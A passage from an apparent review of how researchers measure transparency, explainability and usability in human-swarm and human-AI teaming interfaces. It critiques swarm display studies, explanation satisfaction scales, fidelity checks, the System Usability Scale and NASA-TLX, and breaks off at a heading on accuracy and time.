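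Minimizing interactions may be the wrong goal in any case. An operator who issues no commands is efficient if the swarm is heading for the best site, but otherwise is neglecting to correct it. Roundtree and colleagues came close to this view when they found that some interactions they had called undesirable were associated with better results. For example, extra clicks on sites had a weak positive correlation with correct choices when people used the baseline model on the abstract display.

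The models are harder to compare because everyone used the baseline model last, so its higher accuracy with the abstract display may partly reflect practice. The Vanderbilt participants also tried a third model, an older version of the consensus algorithm, in random order with the consensus model. Some of them therefore had an extra session before using the consensus model, and all of them had one before using the baseline model. The Oregon State participants had no extra session, which gave the abstract display an advantage unrelated to its design.

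### The 2024 redesign

The heavy use of pop-up windows suggested that the abstract icons did not convey enough. Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams redesigned them in *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (2024). On the new display, each swarm's icon identifies the site with the most support and has a bar that rises towards a dotted line at the 50% threshold. A large red cross covers any site the swarm has abandoned, which the earlier display only outlined in red. The display also shows how a command is expected to affect the swarm's choice before the operator issues it.

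The researchers built two versions of the display. The Simple display uses one of three symbols to show whether a command's expected effect is positive, neutral or negative. The Informed display uses arrows to show how support would change and adds a second bar for the likelihood that the swarm will choose the most valuable site. These predictions come from a simple rule applied to the swarm's current state. Twenty-five people used both versions in random order, and the researchers compared their results with existing data from the earlier abstract display.

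| Measure | Earlier abstract display | Simple | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 88.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Decision time | 4.0 min | 4.4 min | 4.4 min |
| Probe accuracy | 89.9% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| Best site as a share of abandoned sites | 43.6% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Abandon commands per decision | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Bhagat Smith and colleagues concluded that the new displays were more transparent, with better performance, understanding and usability. These were the three factors they tested, which no longer included explainability, one of the original three.

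The researchers had made both the task and the questions harder, so the drop in probe accuracy need not mean that people understood less. The earlier task became easier as swarms used up sites, while the new one always left at least four to choose from. The researchers also replaced a yes-or-no question about whether a swarm was likely to choose Site 16 with one about which swarm could reach the best site faster by investigating Site 16. The old and new probe scores are not comparable, because a guess has a 50% chance of being right on the first question and, with four swarms, about a 25% chance on the second.

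But a harder task makes the other comparisons uncertain too. Reaching the same accuracy on harder problems would be an improvement, but its size is unknown because nobody tested the earlier display on those problems. The commands may also have changed. Bhagat Smith and colleagues describe the investigate command as moving 20 drones, but the 2020 papers describe it as moving ten. If both descriptions are correct, each investigate command moved twice as many drones as before.

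Wrong abandonments fell as a share of all abandonments, which the paper treats as evidence of better understanding. But people using the new displays abandoned sites at least ten times as often, so the best site could make up a smaller share even if they abandoned it just as frequently as before. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 4 wrong abandonments per 100 decisions on the earlier display, 7 on the Simple display and 17 on the Informed one. This rough estimate suggests that people became more willing to use the command and more selective about it, without making fewer of these errors overall.

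The evidence for better usability is stronger. Participants almost stopped issuing repeated abandon commands for the same site, which suggests that the red cross made the site's status clear. They also opened far fewer pop-up windows for sites, averaging 11 or 12 right-clicks on sites with the new displays, compared with 82 earlier. The old figure appears to cover both parts of a session and the new ones only one, but doubling the new figures still leaves a reduction of more than two-thirds.

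Both teams concluded that their results showed better transparency, but they relied on opposite patterns of evidence. In 2020, the abstract display had high probe scores but also a high rate of wrong abandonments, and Roundtree and colleagues gave more weight to the probes and performance. Bhagat Smith and colleagues gave more weight to the abandonments in 2024, when the new displays had low probe scores and a low rate of wrong abandonments. Each choice is defensible, but neither team specified beforehand which measure would take priority if the results conflicted, so almost any mixed result could count as an improvement.

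The comparison between the Simple and Informed displays is more reliable because the same people used both on the same kind of problem. Most of the differences were not significant. On hard problems, people using the Informed display chose slightly more valuable sites (97.0 against 95.9), but a larger share of the sites they abandoned were the best available (14.3% against 6.5%). Bhagat Smith and colleagues suggest that the arrows may have been confusing, and that a rule using only the swarm's current state may predict its future behaviour poorly.

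## Explainability: measuring whether the system gives usable reasons

The swarm experiments did not separately measure explainability, or how well a system conveys the reasons for its behaviour. The National Academies committee defines AI explainability as the ability to provide "satisfactory, accurate, and efficient" explanations of a system's results. Explainability is hard to measure partly because an explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another. An operator may be satisfied with a false explanation, for example, so a single score for all three criteria would be hard to interpret.

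### Reasons, displays and models

Transparency is broader than explainability because it also covers the machine's status and plans. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) distinguishes transparency, which discloses information, from explainability, which clarifies it. For example, a fuel reading discloses information, and a note that the vehicle has too little fuel to return clarifies it.

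Interpretability is the degree to which someone who inspects a model, the part of the software that turns inputs into outputs, can follow its workings. People can usually follow a short list of rules but not a large neural network. Engineers can still produce explanations for a neural network with post-hoc methods, which analyse the model's outputs after the fact. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, treat both interpretability and post-hoc explanation as work on the model, separate from the interface that puts the results into a form people can act on. An engineer could therefore make a model more interpretable without changing anything the operator sees.

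A task from *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) helps show the difference. A participant plays the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decides whether to land a probe along a computer-generated trajectory. The commander cannot see the algorithm but can study figures on how the landing would go. The computer then gives its advice with a short explanation, for example that the heating "looks risky" and the acceleration and landing figures look "particularly bad".

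In variations on this task, the system can have one of the three properties without another. If the screen shows the planned path and all the figures but the advice is only "abort", the commander can see the status and the plan but not the reason. Adding an explanation makes the system more explainable, even if the advice comes from a neural network that nobody can interpret. If the advice comes from six simple rules that an engineer could read in a minute, the model is interpretable, but a commander who sees only "abort" still has no explanation.

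Even with the explanation, the commander doesn't know what limit the heating exceeds or how far it would have to fall. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists questions that lead people to seek explanations, including "Why didn't it do z?" and "What would it have done if x were different?" Whether a reason is usable depends on what the operator can do with it. A commander who could adjust the trajectory would need an answer to the second question, but in the actual task the only choices are to land or abort, so the short explanation may be enough.

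Researchers have four main ways of measuring explainability, and they do not all measure the same thing:

| Method | Sample item or calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Expert checklist | An independent judge decides whether the explanation is clear and precise | The explanation |
| User rating | A user rates whether the explanation has sufficient detail | The user's opinion of it |
| Use record | The share of recommendations for which the operator opens the reasons | Its use |
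| Computed property | The share of cases in which a rule given as the explanation produces the model's actual output | The explanation, checked against the model |

### Checklists and satisfaction ratings

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Judges can assess goodness from the explanation alone, before anyone uses the system. The team wrote an Explanation Goodness Checklist for these judges and recommends that they not be the people who built the system. Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel they understand the system, and researchers ask about it after people have used the system. The team's Explanation Satisfaction Scale has much the same content as the checklist, so they differ mainly in who answers and when. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), the satisfaction scale has eight items,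 each with five possible responses.

Judges and users can reasonably disagree about how good an explanation is. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, notes that users may prefer an explanation that is clear but incomplete. An operator with half a minute to approve a vehicle plan may be satisfied to learn that the nearest vehicle lacks the right equipment. A judge looking for completeness would mark the same explanation down if the planner had also factored in fuel and weather.

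The early evidence for the satisfaction scale was thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement that the items were relevant ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across the groups they reported, so some groups fell below the 0.50 benchmark they cite. The items also had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, meaning that answers to different items tended to go together. That is a good sign, but alpha would also be high if users simply liked the system and rated every item generously.

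The team then asked eight volunteers to use the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference, but with so few people it was not significant at the usual 5% level. The printed test statistic, 0.455, does not match the reported probability of about 0.08, though 4.55 would. The volunteers also cannot have used the final scale as *XEQ Scale* describes it, because eight items scored from 1 to 5 give a maximum of 40, and the good explanations averaged more than that. Nine items would give a maximum of 45.

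A more serious problem is that the bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some incorrect statements. Volunteers may have marked them down for being sparse without noticing the errors. The test therefore doesn't show how people would rate an explanation that was detailed, relevant and wrong.

Some questionnaires combine explainability with other qualities. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* describes an experiment with a simulated rescue robot, in which participants rated explainability, understandability and predictability on eight items. The researchers averaged these into one score for perceived understanding. A robot that gave no reasons but behaved predictably could score fairly well, so the score doesn't measure explainability alone.

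Researchers can also ask people which of two explanations they prefer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compares full explanations with contrastive ones, which address why a machine did one thing rather than another. Its preference scale runs from 1 (strongly prefer full) to 5 (strongly prefer contrastive). This comparison removes the problem of some people rating everything generously, but a person who chooses 3 might find both explanations excellent or both useless.

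### Records of use

Researchers can also record whether operators open an explanation, read it and act on it. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a task in which a simulated autonomous system classifies satellite data by whether it shows ground troops. Participants could review a classification to see three pieces of satellite data and the system's confidence. Researchers could easily count these reviews and treat the total as a measure of how useful the evidence was.

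But operators may open the evidence for reasons unrelated to its quality. In this task the system was correct 67% of the time in one condition and 84% in the other. An operator who noticed that the system was often wrong would have good reason to check it more, even if the evidence was no more helpful. A high count could also mean that the main display left out important information, which was the problem with the pop-up windows in the swarm experiment.

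Comparing decisions made with and without the evidence can make useful evidence look harmful, because operators choose when to open it. For example, an operator might open the evidence only for hard classifications. If the operator gets 95% of the easy ones right without it, and the evidence raises accuracy on the hard ones from 60% to 75%, the record will show 75% accuracy with the evidence and 95% without it.

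A fairer test would make the evidence unavailable in some randomly chosen cases. The researcher would then compare all the cases where the operator could open it with all those where the operator could not. In this example, accuracy would be 85% with the evidence available and 77.5% without it. This shows that the evidence helps, but not whether it should be in a separate window. To find out, the researcher could move the most useful item to the main display. If operators then opened the window less and decided just as well, the original display should probably have included that item.

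An operator may also open an explanation without reading it. Eye tracking can show whether and for how long the operator looked at the text, though a long look may mean interest or confusion. It is easier to detect whether operators act on an explanation in a task like the Mars landing, where participants assess the trajectory before they receive the computer's advice and make a final decision afterwards. A change between the two suggests that the advice or its explanation influenced them. Because the two arrive together, researchers would need a comparison group that received only the advice to separate their effects.

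When explanations appear automatically, operators have nothing to open, so there is no record of use. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming, finds that teams often prefer explanations triggered by need over continuous ones. An interface that gives reasons on request suits this preference and can also record the requests. But a low number of requests is ambiguous, because operators may have already understood the machine or been too busy to ask.

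### Fidelity to the model's reasoning

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches how the model reached its output. Researchers can estimate it without asking people to rate the explanation. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) lists several properties that can be computed this way, including correctness, which is close to fidelity. One check on correctness is to scramble the numbers the model learned in training and generate the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it probably didn't depend on what the model had learned. The framework also includes consistency, which is whether repeated runs of an explanation method give the same result for the same case. Consistency does not guarantee fidelity, because a method can give the same wrong explanation every time.

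Another approach is to build a simple copy of the model and count how often the two agree. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) does this for two AI agents, a medic and an engineer, that clear rubble and rescue victims in a simulated disaster. It distils each agent's behaviour into a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to an action. The trees' accuracy ranged from about 83% for the engineer's search behaviour to 100% for both agents' fixed behaviours. At 83%, the tree gives the wrong action about one time in six, and an explanation based on it would then justify something the engineer didn't do.

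Even a tree with perfect accuracy may give the wrong reasons. Suppose the engineer clears rubble when there is a victim behind it, but the tree's rule is that it clears any rubble in a corridor. If all the corridor rubble in the simulation has victims behind it, and no other rubble does, the two rules produce identical actions. In a building where some corridor rubble has no victim behind it, the rules would produce different actions, and an operator who had learned the tree's rule would be surprised. Agreement on actions is therefore a weaker form of fidelity than agreement on reasons, though it is much easier to calculate.

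In the same study, human observers judged whether each explanation was reasonable and whether it was helpful, then predicted what the agent would do next. The two judgments measure opinion, while the prediction has a correct answer and belongs with measures of comprehension.

Researchers who create a fault know what a correct explanation of it should mention. *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* reports tests on simulated faults in a spacecraft's thrusters and reaction wheels, which spin to turn the spacecraft. The tests covered LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Both identified the relevant inputs accurately for severe faults, but did worse as faults became subtler. This is a practical drawback because operators are more likely to need help with subtle faults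 than with obvious ones.

Knowing which fault occurred does not show how the model detected it. The model might detect a failing thruster from an irrelevant input that happened to change at the same time. A faithful explanation would name that input, but this test would count that explanation as a mistake. Poor scores could therefore come from either the explanation method or the model.

High fidelity isn't enough for explainability either, since no operator could use a complete record of a neural network's calculations.

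### Preferred explanations and helpful ones

Researchers need to measure both preference and results to find out whether people prefer the explanations that help them. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) evaluates explanation types in a dynamic simulator by measuring performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. A study that measured only preference could recommend an explanation that people liked but that distracted them from the spacecraft. Preference ratings also need careful interpretation, because people may credit an explanation for a good result they would have achieved without it.

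Some evidence from air traffic control suggests that users can prefer a system without explanations even when the explanations help them. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, heatmaps that highlighted the basis for the AI's advice reduced workload, yet some experienced controllers preferred a black-box version, perhaps because they found the heatmaps unnecessary or unfamiliar. A designer who followed their preference would have given up the reduction in workload. But lower workload is only one kind of benefit, and it would not justify an explanation that led to worse decisions.

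An explanation can also help in some situations and make little difference in others. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* reports an experiment in which people diagnosed spacecraft faults with basic or advanced explanations from an AI. They did worse when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, but advanced explanations were particularly effective at improving their performance in those cases. Averaging over all cases would understate how much the advanced explanations helped under high uncertainty. A single preference rating collected at the end has the same weakness because it combines easy and hard cases.

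The kind of explanation matters as well as the amount. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared a wide range of explanation types in a study of 286 people. Their results favoured counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the system to reach a different result. These are clearly useful to operators who can change the plan. The team also noted that the field had no standard metric or experimental procedure for comparing explanations, so it is hard to tell whether the type that does best in one study would do best in another.

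These measures do not capture some effects of explanations. As part of a project on firefighting teams of people and AI agents, Verhagen studied decisions in morally sensitive situations. People took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. That effect might make an explanation worth giving even if it did not affect users' satisfaction or the speed of the decision.

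### When a satisfying explanation is wrong

People can be satisfied with an explanation that leaves out the system's actual reason for a decision, so their satisfaction is not enough to show that the explanation is good. Suppose the vehicle planner chooses a farther vehicle over the nearest one because of an airspace restriction that has since ended. A separate program, which has no access to the planner's calculation, generates the explanation that the farther vehicle has a better camera. This is true, and the operator finds it convincing and approves the plan. If the screen had shown the restriction instead, the operator would have known from the intelligence report that it no longer applied and could have corrected the planner.

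The false explanation would probably score higher on a satisfaction scale. None of the nine draft items by Hoffman and colleagues covers whether the explanation matches the machine's real reasoning, and most users would have no way to answer one that did. The closest item is about whether the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool, and an operator who believed the false explanation about the camera could sincerely agree that it does.

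Fluent wording may make such mistakes harder to catch. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes after reading its fluent explanations, but 37.5% after seeing only its estimated chance of being right. The differences between the four kinds of support fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), so this evidence is only suggestive. The article concludes, more cautiously, that explanations help or hurt depending on whether the reader can check them. An operator can check a claim about an airspace restriction against a report, but would find it much harder to check whether the camera was really the planner's reason.

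Satisfaction still matters, because operators can ignore even a faithful explanation if they find it tedious or confusing. In the air traffic control study, the type of explanation affected people's willingness to use the AI. Satisfaction may also reflect a sensible judgement about time, as when an operator prefers the one reason that matters to a list of twenty.

Satisfaction with the explanation should be measured separately from satisfaction with the system. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that explanations should increase trust and satisfaction only when this is justified. The operator who learns about the obsolete restriction should think less of the plan, but may find the explanation very useful. A questionnaire that asks about the system and the explanation together would not distinguish these reactions, and could give the explanation a lower score because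 it revealed a mistake.

A designer can use fidelity checks to rule out explanations that misrepresent the planner's reasoning, then use satisfaction ratings from users to help choose among the rest. A one-line note and a page of constraints would both report the airspace restriction accurately, but the operator might read the note and skip the page.

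## Usability: ease of use and what it says about transparency

When an operator skips a page of faithful constraints because the reasons in it take too much work to find, the problem is usability. ISO 9241-11, an international standard on how people interact with systems, provides the standard definition of usability as the extent to which particular people can use a product to reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular setting. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach the goals, efficiency is how much time and effort this takes, and satisfaction is how well the experience meets their needs and expectations. Usability therefore depends on the user and the task as well as the display, so a display that suits a trained operator with one swarm may be unusable for a novice with four.

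The ISO definition of usability includes effectiveness and efficiency, which overlap with task performance. In the swarm experiments, the share of correct choices measures effectiveness and decision time measures efficiency, but Roundtree and colleagues counted both as performance. A researcher who follows the ISO definition and finds that usability predicts performance may be partly correlating a measure with itself. For example, if a usability score is the average of three unrelated, equally variable measures, one of which is the share of correct choices, the score will correlate with that share at 1/√3, or about 0.58. One way to avoid this is to count success and speed as performance and use "usability" only for the effort of working with the interface and people's opinion of it.

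### Operating the controls and understanding the machine

An interface can be easy to operate without making the machine easy to understand, and the reverse is also possible. In the vehicle case, the planner's screen might have a clear map and a large "accept" button that anyone could learn to use in a minute, but give no reason for passing over the nearest vehicle. Another screen might show at a glance that an old airspace restriction ruled out the nearest vehicle, but require the operator to go through five menus to remove the restriction.

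Either kind of difficulty can cause the same extra click. On the swarm displays, operators had to select the site again before confirming a repeated command. In the interactions paper, Roundtree and colleagues suggest that people sometimes forgot this step, which would have led to unnecessary clicks. They propose leaving the site selected, which would change the controls without giving the operator any new information about the swarm.

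Operators may have repeated abandon commands for a different reason. When a swarm moved to a new base, a few drones sometimes got lost and stayed behind. Because drones received commands only at the base, the lost ones never received the abandon command and could go on supporting a site that the operator had told the swarm to ignore. An operator who saw that support was still above zero might reasonably conclude that the command had failed and send it again. Easier controls would only have made this mistake quicker to repeat, because the operator needed to know about the lost drones.

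### The System Usability Scale

Questionnaires are the usual way to measure satisfaction, and one of the most common is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke developed at Digital Equipment Corporation in the 1980s. After using a system, people rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and earn the answer minus 1. The even-numbered ones are unfavourable and earn 5 minus the answer. Here is one invented set of answers:

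| Statement, shortened | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 3 |
| 8. It is awkward to use | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
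| 10. I had a lot to learn first | 3 | 2 |

The points add up to 31, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 77.5 out of 100. The score is not a percentage, and evaluators usually compare it with scores for other systems, which average about 68.

None of the ten statements measures whether the user knows what the system is doing or why. The closest is the one about confidence, but an operator can be confident and wrong. A panel that shows the planner's reasons makes the screen more complex, so the statement about complexity could even lower the score of a more transparent system. An operator who accepts every plan without reading it could easily give the answers in the table.

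The 2020 swarm experiments did not use the SUS. Roundtree and colleagues took low frustration as a sign of satisfaction, and in the interactions paper they recommend adding a satisfaction questionnaire. Their results suggest that a single frustration score is not enough. With the consensus model, frustration was lower on the abstract display (4.65 against 7.43), but with the baseline model it was higher (7.14 against 3.77). The displays had not changed, so frustration must have depended partly on the algorithm or the order of the sessions.

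### Workload and the direction of a scale

The frustration figures come from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a workload questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. To set the weights, participants compare the six items in all 15 possible pairs and choose the item in each pair that contributed more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times the participant chose it, from 0 to 5.

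In HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the performance item has people rate how successful they think they were from "good" to "poor", while the other items run from "low" to "high". A high number means more workload on every item, but on the performance item it also means that people think they did badly.

| Item | Rating (0–100) | Times chosen | Contribution (rating × times chosen / 15) |
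|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 23.3 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 4 | 16.0 |
| Performance | 20 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Effort | 50 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Overall workload | | | 52.0 |

The person in this invented example thinks they did well, so they rate their performance 20. If they had assumed that high meant good and marked 80, the item would have contributed 16 points instead of 4, and their overall workload score would have been 64. *Tipping the Scales* (Taylor, 2026), a dissertation on the questionnaire's design, found that the reversed scale contributes to confusion and wrong responses.

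Researchers can misread the scale too. In the visualization paper, the average performance figure was 10.69 for the every-drone display and 5.10 for the abstract one. Roundtree and colleagues interpret this as better performance with the every-drone display, and call for more research into why people using the abstract display felt they had performed less well. But the six averages for each display add up to its published overall workload, apart from rounding (62.15 against 62.14 for the every-drone display, and 57.05 against 57.06 for the abstract one). The averages are therefore weighted contributions to workload, so on the standard scale 10.69 is the worse result. If the participants' form ran the other way, the paper's interpretation would be right, but the workload totals would be wrong because they would count good performance as extra workload.

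The standard reading also fits the other evidence better. People using the abstract display made more correct choices, and they rated their ability to choose the best site slightly higher on a separate seven-point question (5.54 versus 5.25). The weighted figures alone cannot confirm this reading, because a large contribution can come from a poor rating or from a participant who often chose performance in the paired comparisons. Publishing the ratings and weights separately would remove this ambiguity.

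The performance item also accounts for the whole difference in overall workload between the two displays. Without it, the other items contribute 51.5 for the every-drone display and 52.0 for the abstract one. Roundtree and colleagues concluded that the abstract display lowered workload, but on these figures its users mostly just felt more successful, and they reported significantly more mental demand (23.6 against 19.3). The evidence for lower workload is stronger with the baseline model, where the abstract display still has the lower total without the performance item (45.5 against 51.3).

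Some researchers would change the questionnaire. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, replaced the performance item with one on the demands of monitoring one's own performance, and the frustration item with one on emotional demand. Their analysis favoured the new version as a measure of workload. Others defend the weighting step, which many researchers skip to save time. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) compares the questionnaire with and without weighting, and concludes that the weighted version offers more insight while placing a reasonable burden on participants.

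The interactions paper has a similar problem with a different scale. After the experiment, people using the every-drone display ranked the two decision models, with 1 as the better rank. Roundtree and colleagues report that these people understood the consensus model better, but its average rank for understanding was 1.79, compared with 1.21 for the baseline model. The participants' seven-point ratings also favored the baseline model, which averaged 5.93, compared with 4.89 for the consensus model.

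### Clutter

Instead of asking people whether a display is hard to read, researchers can measure how full it is. Roundtree and colleagues define clutter as the area that objects cover divided by the total area of the display. Their screen had 2,073,600 pixels, and the main items took up these shares of it:

| Item | Pixels | Share of screen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed panels and menus | 493,414 | 23.8% |
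| Four swarm icons | 9,856 | 0.5% |
| Sixteen site icons | 27,520 | 1.3% |
| All 800 drones | 51,200 | 2.5% |
| One site window | 32,922 | 1.6% |
| One swarm window | 25,740 | 1.2% |

With all sixteen sites visible and no windows open, the every-drone display covers about 28.1% of the screen and the abstract display about 25.6%. Two open site windows cover 65,844 pixels, more than all the drones together, so the abstract display is more cluttered by this measure when it has two more site windows open than the every-drone display. Roundtree and colleagues found this pattern, with 31.4% of the screen covered in the abstract display and 30.1% in the every-drone display.

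The figures for the abstract display may be wrong, however. The lowest value reported for it is about 27.9%, and half of the values recorded during answers lie between 28% and 29%. If the display covers only about 26% without windows, people must have had windows open at all of the more than 300 probes, and nearly the same area of windows open at half of them. A simpler explanation is that the calculation included the 800 drones, which the abstract display does not show. Removing them would lower its average to 28.9%, making it the less cluttered display, though people using it would still have had more windows open on average.

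These windows probably explain why more clutter went with better answers, since opening one covered part of the map but often supplied the answer. On the abstract display with the baseline model, clutter in the 15 seconds before a question about the future had a correlation of 0.45 with answering correctly. Roundtree and colleagues also suggest that people learned when to expect questions and opened windows beforehand. More careful participants may have opened more windows as well. The correlation therefore does not show that clutter helps people understand a swarm.

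Covered area is also a crude measure of how hard something is to find. Eight hundred moving dots spread over a map may be much more distracting than two still windows at the edge, though the dots cover fewer pixels. Nobody recorded where the windows were, so Roundtree and colleagues assumed that they never overlapped anything. When they applied the same method to the area within 500 metres of a swarm or site, the result reached 177%, although the share of an area that is covered cannot exceed 100%.

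A better test would keep the information the same and change only its arrangement. For example, one group could have the support figures in windows over the map and another in a side panel. If the second group found the right figure faster, the windows would have been getting in the way. With the existing data, the harm of covering the map cannot be separated from the benefit of having the figures.

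### Clicks, distance and gaze

Interaction counts are easy to collect because computers record every click, and they don't rely on anyone's opinion. But they are hard to interpret because researchers disagree about whether more interaction is good or bad. In 2020, Roundtree and colleagues expected operators to need fewer interactions with the better display. In the 2024 redesign, people gave an average of 4.7 commands per decision with the Simple display and 5.4 with the Informed one, up from 2.6 with the earlier display. Bhagat Smith and colleagues took the increase as a sign that operators were more involved.

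Both views can be right, because people give few commands for different reasons. An operator may see that the swarm is doing well, may have stopped paying attention, or may be relying on the swarm too much. The number of commands could be the same in all three cases, but other records could help to tell them apart:

| Reason for few commands | Where the operator looks | What happens when the swarm favours a poor site |
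|---|---|---|
| The situation is clear and the swarm is doing well | At the favoured site and the alternatives | The operator steps in early |
| The operator has disengaged | Rarely at that swarm | The operator steps in late or not at all |
| The operator relies on the swarm too much | At the favoured site, seldom at the alternatives | The operator sees the choice and lets it stand |

The last column requires trials in which the swarm is heading for a mistake.

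The click record also shows whether people finished an action after being interrupted. A display that is easy to return to should help them do so. With the consensus model, probes interrupted people in the middle of an action 13% of the time on the every-drone display and 47% of the time on the abstract one. In the interactions paper, Roundtree and colleagues report that people completed about 99% of interrupted actions on both displays. But these percentages seem to include probes that interrupted nothing. For example, the every-drone figure for comprehension questions, 99.11%, is 111 out of 112, but only about 15 of those questions interrupted an action. Among actions that were interrupted, people completed about 41 of 45 (91%) on the every-drone display and 154 of 158 (97%) on the abstract one. With only four failures on each display, that difference could easily be due to chance.

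Roundtree and colleagues had no eye tracker, so they used the mouse to estimate where people were paying attention. They measured the distance between each click and the swarm or site in the current question. This distance averaged 758 pixels on the every-drone display and 851 on the abstract one while a question was being read out. They considered shorter distances better because distant objects take more time and effort to reach.

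The extra 93 pixels, from 758 to 851, would typically add only two or three hundredths of a second when pointing to a site icon about 41 pixels wide. This estimate uses Fitts's law, a standard model of pointing in which the time to reach an object rises with the logarithm of its distance divided by its width. The distances are also a poor guide to attention. The command buttons were in a corner of the screen, so an operator giving a command could click far from a site while thinking about it. An operator reading an open window might not click at all.

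Eye tracking would show whether the operator looked at the right site, how long it took to find, and how many other objects the operator checked first. This would measure the effect of clutter more directly than covered area does. It could also distinguish an operator who is quietly reading from one who is looking elsewhere. But it would not show what the operator concluded, since someone can look at a site's green half and still misjudge its value.

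### Whether a usable interface is a transparent one

Usability is arguably evidence of transparency, because supervising a machine well requires knowing what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. If people can supervise it effectively, with little effort and to their own satisfaction, the interface must have given them this knowledge. Bhagat Smith and colleagues also link usability to transparency because it interacts with fifteen other transparency factors.

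The argument depends on the task requiring that knowledge. It is weak when the operator could succeed by accepting every plan unread, and stronger when the operator has to find errors or choose between plans that look equally good. Even then, an operator who has learned that plans with long routes are usually bad might reject the bad plans without understanding any of them.

It also assumes that people's ratings reflect how well the interface informed them. The swarm experiments give some reason to doubt this. After each session, participants rated the effectiveness of the three commands from 1 to 7. With the consensus model, people using the abstract display rated the abandon command at 6.18, significantly higher than the other group's 4.82. But they showed no sign of using it more wisely. The best site made up a larger share of the sites they abandoned, though this difference was not significant.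 Operators can find a command effective because it reliably does what they order, even when the order is a mistake.

Ratings of the decide command depended on the algorithm. When people moved from the consensus model to the baseline model, the ratings rose from 5.29 to 6.79 on the display that showed every drone and from 5.57 to 6.54 on the abstract display. The button was the same, but under the baseline model the swarm could not choose a site without it. Practice with the commands may also have contributed to the increase.

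People using the every-drone display rated their understanding about one point higher on the seven-point scale with the baseline model. Their accuracy rose from 59% to 80% on questions about what the swarms were currently doing, but fell from 72% to 65% on comprehension questions and from 65% to 52% on questions about the future. Neither fall was significant, so the safest conclusion is that people felt they understood more without getting better at the harder questions. They may have felt this way because they directed the swarms themselves.

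The evidence on whether appearance affects perceived usability is mixed. In *What is beautiful is usable* (2000), Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar had people use simulated cash machines that varied in attractiveness and ease of use. Attractiveness affected how usable people later thought the machines were, but actual usability did not. Tuch and colleagues found the opposite in a 2012 experiment with an online shop. The shop's appearance did not affect how usable people thought it was, but poor usability made it seem less attractive. Neither system was an autonomous machine that people had to supervise, so these results show only that appearance can influence a usability rating.

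Poor usability is more informative than good usability, because an operator cannot learn much from a display that is too hard to read. The people who confused Site 3 with Swarm III had the right information on the screen and still gave wrong answers. Fixing a fault like this may well improve understanding. But if people find the display easy to use, the researcher still has to ask them what the swarm is doing to find out whether they understand it.

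## Performance: what task results can show about an interface

Researchers usually measure a human-machine team's performance by its accuracy and the time it takes. Team performance differs from the machine's accuracy, which is the score the team would get if the operator accepted every recommendation, and from the operator's skill, which is the score the operator would get alone. Suppose the vehicle planner picks the right vehicle on 75% of missions, the operator would pick it on 80% without help, and together they pick it on 85%. A better planner or a more experienced operator could raise the 85% without any change to the interface.

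Team performance and skill can also move in opposite directions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people in which AI help improved results on tasks such as arithmetic. But people who lost the help after about ten minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it, which scoring only the assisted work would not have shown.

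### Accuracy, time and recovery

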